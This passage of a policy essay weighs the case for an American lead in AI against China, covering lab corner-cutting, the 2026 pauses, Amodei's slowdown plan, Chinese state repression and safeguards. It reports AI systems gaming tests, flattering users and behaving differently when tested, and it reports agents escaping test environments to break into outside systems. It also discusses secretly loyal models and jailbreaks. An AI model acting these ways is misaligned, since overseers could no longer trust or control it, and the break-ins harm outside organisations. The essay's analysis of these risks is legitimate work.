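In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that AI companies were already cutting corners in 2025. He first cites the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which each company said it might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

Brundage also looks at how long companies let outsiders test a model before release. Companies typically reported periods of a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding systems, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems.

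Short tests are a bigger problem if models behave differently during testing. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour.

Brundage's other example is security. RAND researchers found in 2024 that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out skilled government hackers, though the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google suggest the danger is real. Weak security also undermines the claim that a lead buys time, because theft can erase the lead.

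This is good evidence that companies release models before they are ready, but weaker evidence about why. Fixing a model's faults is difficult, and a company without competitors might also miss some. The competition Brundage describes is mostly between American companies, so ending the rivalry with China would not end it.

Governments can cut corners on safety too. Rendall and colleagues note that early in 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

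### If nobody can control the winner's AI

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks speeding up to gain a lead would not make anyone safer. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, he contrasts an arms race with a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either finishes.

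Tegmark considers the contest for AGI a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If the coalition speeds up, he expects China to do the same and both to neglect safety. The first AGI would then take power from both the winning and losing governments. He argues that researchers mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. Brundage makes a similar distinction between systems that know what people want and systems that care about it.

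The value of a lead depends on how long it takes to learn to control AGI. Suppose researchers are equally likely to need any amount of extra time from zero to ten years. A seven-month lead would then be enough about 6% of the time, and a two-year lead 20% of the time. If they need at most two extra years, a two-year lead would always be enough. Tegmark doubts that researchers will solve the problem in time but doesn't estimate how much longer they need.

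He challenges companies that say they have a secret plan for control. In his view, a company with a real plan would publish it, because a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AGI. This argument is persuasive unless the plan would also help competitors build more capable systems.

Tegmark proposes instead that each country develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI built for specific purposes, and allow any AI that meets its national safety standards. Companies would have to show with numbers that AGI was safe before developing or releasing it, just as jet engine makers must show that the risk of failure is below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks the United States and China would both adopt such rules out of self-interest, without a treaty, and later press other countries to follow.

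That is plausible only if both governments fear losing control more than losing the race. A reader of his essay suggested that people who disagree about racing often disagree about whether loss of control or lasting authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Tegmark's standard would also affect much more than AGI. Companies sell AI agents as ordinary tools, but some of the agents they tested in 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do.

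### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and entered outside systems without permission. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face and later reached a German software wiki and Australian government websites. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

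These failures fit the view that competing companies move too fast but don't prove it, because a careful lab might also have underestimated its agents. They more strongly support Tegmark's premise that developers can't yet reliably control their most capable systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work temporarily. In August OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic halted hacking tests that involved outside systems and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models and cancelled a release planned for October.

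So companies in a race do sometimes slow down. But these companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and only for weeks or months, to repair particular systems. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a leader to stop before a disaster, when its models seem to be working and a rival may be gaining on it.

Both companies also stopped without an order from Washington. This suggests that fear of an accident, or of being blamed for one, can briefly outweigh fear of a competitor. It is weak evidence about whether a company would pause for a year, since it would lose far more customers and investment.

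### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a longer slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a large group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage across the internet.

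His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

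Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so there was little to learn from studying them. He wants to slow down now because today's models have the faults that researchers need to understand.

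If he is right, a lead is most useful late in the race, when there are powerful models to study. A lead is also hardest to give up then, because each month brings the largest gain in ability and rivals have the most to fear.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Evaluators can make corner-cutting more visible, but they don't slow anyone down. Even Anthropic, which asked for slower progress, made a general slowdown depend on others, as one would expect if American companies are each other's closest rivals.

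The plan's first two steps would help American companies work together to use their lead for safety. They would also reduce the danger of too much information, provided the evaluators told competitors about a company's precautions but not its latest capabilities.

### Who cited China as a reason to continue

Trump said the United States could not afford to lose the race to China and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In August, before Amodei's essay appeared, Zuckerberg had written that measures were needed to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

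Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China and accepts that their lead limits how far they can slow down on their own. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the essay. He asks why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

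Amodei thinks America can give up some of its lead to work on safety, while Trump wants to protect the lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always takes as much care as its lead allows, because it knows that a disaster would ruin the winner too. A president who considers the danger a hoax has no such reason to take care, so a lead improves safety only if the people who hold it believe that they need safety.

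Beijing has not welcomed the idea either. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Chinese readers could easily see it that way, since the plan also aims to keep America ahead. That aim may help a slowdown win support in Washington, but it also means the slowdown does little to reduce enmity in Beijing.

### Whether slowing down would cost the lead

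The pauses of 2026 did not visibly reduce the United States' lead. China was about as far behind in November as in July. The best American model in the November comparison came from Anthropic, so OpenAI's pauses did not stop American progress as a whole. But the pauses were short, their effects may appear later, and tighter chip controls may have slowed China in the meantime.

Amodei wants to gain a year or two, which is longer than the American lead. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in 12 months, and American labs halve their speed to make it 24. If Chinese labs continued at full speed, American labs would go from seven months ahead to five months behind. If half of China's progress came from following American labs, Chinese labs would slow to three-quarters of their speed, and American labs would still be about a month ahead.

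How much China depends on American progress therefore matters a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These labs distill American models and copy proven methods, and they can buy training data once it has become cheap. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven. It concludes that limiting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

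If American labs instead kept building but waited longer to release their models, ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or grow, because Chinese labs would have older models to learn from. The gap between released models might still shrink at first. An extra six-month delay could make a seven-month lead look like one month until Chinese progress slowed, and politicians might panic.

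Delaying releases would give companies more time for testing, but it would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened before the models reached the public. It also would not slow labs' internal use of AI to build better AI, the first of Amodei's two concerns.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. In that case, the American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. This argument would also be weaker if Chinese labs copied American ones.

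China might also combine its computing power in one project. If four American labs split a ninefold advantage equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, but if ten did, each would have slightly less. Parrack's argument is therefore stronger if American computing power stays concentrated in a few companies, or if they can work together.

He adds that a steadier pace might not be slower, because failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab that works at full speed but loses two months of the year to such setbacks makes ten months of progress, slightly less than it would make by working all year at 85% of full speed. But slower labs would have setbacks too, and nobody yet knows how many a steadier pace would avoid.

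## Whether American dominance would be safer than Chinese dominance

The case for an American lead depends on a value judgement as well as on forecasts about technology. Its supporters believe that AI dominance by the Chinese Communist Party would be much worse than dominance by the United States. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the United States should race, because the choice involves three comparisons that people often merge:

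- American dominance against Chinese dominance
- American dominance against a balance of power, in which neither country can overpower the other
- dominance by either country against loss of control over AI

A person can prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance and still prefer a balance of power to either. They can also think that losing control of AI would be so bad that it hardly matters which country wins the race.

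### How the Chinese state already uses AI

There is good evidence that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI for repression. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese models and read procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They found AI in policing, courts and prisons. Beijing is pressing courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences as well as to draft paperwork, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

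The Chinese state also pays for language models that companies would not build by themselves. Few customers want an expensive model that works in Uyghur or Tibetan, but the government wants one and openly says it is for monitoring and controlling what people say in those languages. It hopes to use the same technology to watch Uyghurs and Tibetans abroad.

In China, censorship begins before a model reaches the public. Under a national standard, developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper to obey the rules.

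Procurement documents and job advertisements are better evidence of what officials want than of what works. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study. But much of the evidence comes from Chinese agencies and companies, and it fits what researchers have documented in Xinjiang.

Ryan and colleagues accept that AI has also harmed people in democracies, for example through racial profiling by police software and automated demands for debts people did not owe. They think the difference is intent, since these harms mostly came from neglect, while the Chinese Communist Party designs its systems for political control. A more practical difference is that victims in a democracy can sue, campaign and vote. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices, such as intimidation and executive overreach, that can also occur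 in democracies. On that view, the comparison depends on how common these practices are in each country and how easily citizens can stop them.

Most of this evidence concerns repression inside China. An American victory might not end that repression, since Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would leave the party free to continue it. Less of the evidence concerns what a dominant China would do to everyone else. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and its fishing fleets have begun using AI systems that give them an advantage over local fishers off West Africa and in the Pacific. These exports and fishing practices can do serious harm, but they don't show that Beijing wants to govern other countries.

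### Whether AI could make the party's rule permanent

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear that AI will replace the soldiers, police and censors that dictators depend on. Such people have sometimes changed the course of events by refusing orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in May 1989, other commanders obeyed, and the army crushed the protests.

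Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that AI now does much of the work, but that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. The researchers expect this need to shrink. Police and soldiers will be harder to replace, because their work also requires reliable robots.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. An AI agent doesn't fear prison or feel loyalty to the regime, so it might break the law or undermine the government. AI would also put many people out of work and leave them resentful.

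The point about disloyal AI holds only if developers fail to control it. A state that could control its AI would have more obedient enforcers than any earlier dictator had. Unemployment threatens such a state less than it seems to, because people without jobs cannot strike. In 1980, Polish shipyard workers forced a communist government to negotiate, partly because the economy needed their labour. A government whose factories ran on AI would have less reason to negotiate.

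AI could therefore make the party's rule last much longer, but only if the party could control the AI. If nobody can control it, both countries lose regardless of which one builds it first, as Tegmark argues.

### Reasons to think a Chinese-led future would be less bad

Some writers on AI risk think people in the West exaggerate how much worse a Chinese victory would be. One of their arguments is that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with power might make it more careful. A government that tolerates no rivals should see an uncontrollable superintelligence as a threat to its rule. The party also already supervises China's technology companies closely, while American officials are reluctant to interfere with private companies.

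Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news, which weakens this argument. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. A Chinese engineer who noticed a dangerous model would have to warn the party privately, while an American engineer could also go to Congress or the press.

The same writers suggest that a party with nothing to fear might repress people less. If drones could stop any uprising, leaders could safely ignore critical speech. But AI also makes repression cheaper, and entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control. Freedom to criticise a government nobody can change would also be worth much less than freedom to replace it.

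Others, looking much further ahead, think most people in a rich, AI-run China might live comfortably, but that the Communist Party would prevent the open argument through which societies correct their moral mistakes. Campaigns against slavery and for women's votes, for example, succeeded by challenging authorities who at first opposed them. Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's culture but is a democracy, suggests that the problem is the party's rule and not Chinese culture.

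How carefully each country develops AI also matters. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In tests by the US government's CAISI, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Criminals could therefore misuse the Chinese model more easily, but that doesn't mean it was more likely to escape human control. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were American.

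None of these arguments makes Chinese dominance attractive. They weaken the case for preferring American dominance most on loss of control, because neither country has shown it could manage a superintelligence. American dominance would still be much better for political freedom, provided the United States stays a democracy after it wins.

### Whether the winner would remain a democracy

AI that could replace a dictator's enforcers could also replace the Americans who might refuse a president's unlawful order. If a plan to cancel an election needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the plan has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%.

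The danger also comes from people other than presidents. The head of an intelligence agency might have sole access to the agency's most capable model. An AI company could train a system to be secretly loyal to its chief executive and sell that system to the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman list this kind of concentration of power as one of three dangers of a race.

A dispute in 2026 showed how the American government responds when a supplier limits how its AI can be used. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign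 adversaries.

Two federal courts then reached different results under different laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reported that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks.

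A military has good reason to want weapons that no supplier can switch off. But if a company loses its defence business because its model refuses certain tasks, its competitors have a reason to build models that refuse less.

Trump has also used his influence over Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors that month to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and that the board did so 11 days after Huang left. A president who can influence who runs such a company could gain considerable power over AI without any new law.

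The usual checks still work to some extent. In the same month, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The incoming majority plans to investigate AI companies, chip exports and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance. Chinese voters have no comparable way to restrain Xi.

However, Congress can't force a president to obey its laws. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow some congressional instructions to the Pentagon. It calls on Congress to respond through its spending power, investigations and, if necessary, impeachment. These tools work because a president needs money, soldiers and officials, and AGI could reduce that need.

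An American victory would be safer than a Chinese one mainly because the United States has elections and independent courts. But a lead large enough for the United States to overpower China could also weaken those protections.

### How other countries might respond

An American might see US dominance as protection, but people elsewhere would live under a government they didn't elect. According to Gallup's polling, both the United States and China have negative net approval ratings worldwide. Many people might therefore prefer that neither country dominate, even if they would choose the United States over China.

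American allies also have reasons for concern. Ryan and colleagues, who work in Australia, describe the Chinese system as far worse but note that the second Trump administration dropped the civil-rights protections in Biden's AI policy. An ally that accepts American dominance because of today's policies would have little protection if a later president changed them.

Political scientists disagree about whether a single dominant power makes peace more likely. Some think it can keep order because no other state dares to challenge it. Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable, because each watches the other and responds to its moves. Power transition theorists think the danger is greatest when a rising state begins to overtake the dominant one.

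American power was close to unrivalled in the 1990s, but it had clear limits. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 over Washington's objections. If an American lead in AI had similar limits, other countries could pool their researchers and chips, buy from China or refuse to follow American rules. Some already control things American labs need. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and South Korea make many of the best chips.

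If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, its dominance might last. But if the US government abused that power, no foreign government could resist it, and American courts might not be able to either.

### Putting the three comparisons together

A simple example shows why preferring American dominance to Chinese dominance doesn't settle whether the US should race. Suppose racing doubles the chance of losing control of AI, and holding back makes a balance of power possible. The values and chances below are invented.

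| Outcome | Value | Chance if America races | Chance if America holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0 | 30% | 15% |
| Chinese dominance | 20 | 20% | 25% |
| American dominance | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Balance of power | 70 | 0% | 50% |
| Average value | | 29 | 45 |

With these values, holding back is better than racing, even though American dominance is valued more than twice as highly as Chinese dominance. Racing would be better only if a balance of power were valued below 38. Someone might value it that low because two heavily armed rivals could still go to war and the Chinese Communist Party would go on repressing people in China.

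If Chinese dominance were as bad as losing control, the result would hardly change, because racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by only five percentage points. Racing would then be better if a balance of power were worth less than 40. If holding back instead raised the chance of Chinese dominance to 45% and cut the chance of a balance of power to 30%, racing would be better if a balance were worth less than 50. That threshold would rise to 67 if Chinese dominance were as bad as losing control.

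The harm Chinese rule would do therefore strengthens the case for racing only to the extent that racing would make such rule less likely. Describing the horrors of Xinjiang supports part of that case, but an advocate of racing also has to show that a race would greatly reduce the chance of Chinese dominance without adding too much danger of its own.

The outcomes in the table can also lead to one another. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and could not easily have other people check it. An attempted coup would therefore give a disloyal AI a good opportunity to take control.

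### Safeguards and which of them exist

Several safeguards could make an American or allied project less dangerous to its own citizens and to other countries, but as of early December 2026 most were proposals, drafts or voluntary promises.

| Safeguard | Abuse it should prevent | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control with allies | Washington uses AGI against its partners' wishes | No public agreement gives allies a vote |
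| Legal limits on military AI | Commanders use AI for unlawful attacks | A Pentagon directive exists, and Congress has not finished a stronger law |
| Limits on AI surveillance | Agencies monitor citizens on a huge scale | Congress has passed no specific safeguard |
| Limits built in by companies | The government uses a model for tasks its maker considers unsafe | Anthropic has them, but the Pentagon can exclude its products |
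| Outside audits | Companies hide dangerous behaviour or secret loyalties | Companies have promised auditors by the end of the year |

The most detailed legal limits are in a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, records of how they chose targets and a database of failures. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

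Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not become law by early December. Even if the bill passes, the Pentagon office that would test these weapons may be too small for the job, since the administration asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for limits in the final bill.

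The Pentagon is preparing to put autonomous weapons under a single commander. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that on 3 December it published a timetable for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support in Congress is uncertain. One command could apply the same safety rules everywhere, but it would also give a few officers control over many weapons that need few human crews.

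Human supervision protects people from a runaway weapon better than from a commander who gives an unlawful order. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a law could require military AI to refuse them too. Programmers would find it hard to define such orders in advance, and a model that refused too often could fail in a real war. A second approval from outside the chain of command would help with the hardest cases. If three people had to approve a dangerous use, and each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, all three would agree only 0.1% of the time. But a president who appointed all three could choose people who would agree.

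Americans' protection from government surveillance still depends largely on what companies are willing to sell. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomes the California ruling but argues that private contract negotiations should not decide how far the government can watch its citizens. He wants Congress to set the limits by law. A law would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by changing companies.

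Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in a model, but the White House accord that provides for auditors is voluntary. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. The new Congress could take up the bill in January, though Trump could veto it.

Allies may find it hardest to get a lasting say over American AGI. In 1943 the United States promised Britain not to use the atomic bomb against another country without British consent. Congress ended most nuclear sharing in 1946, with most members unaware of the agreement, and Britain gave up its right of consent two years later. Britain then built its own bomb. An ally would therefore need more than a promise. The Netherlands, for example, could demand a vote in return for exporting its chipmaking machines, but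 only while American companies still needed them.
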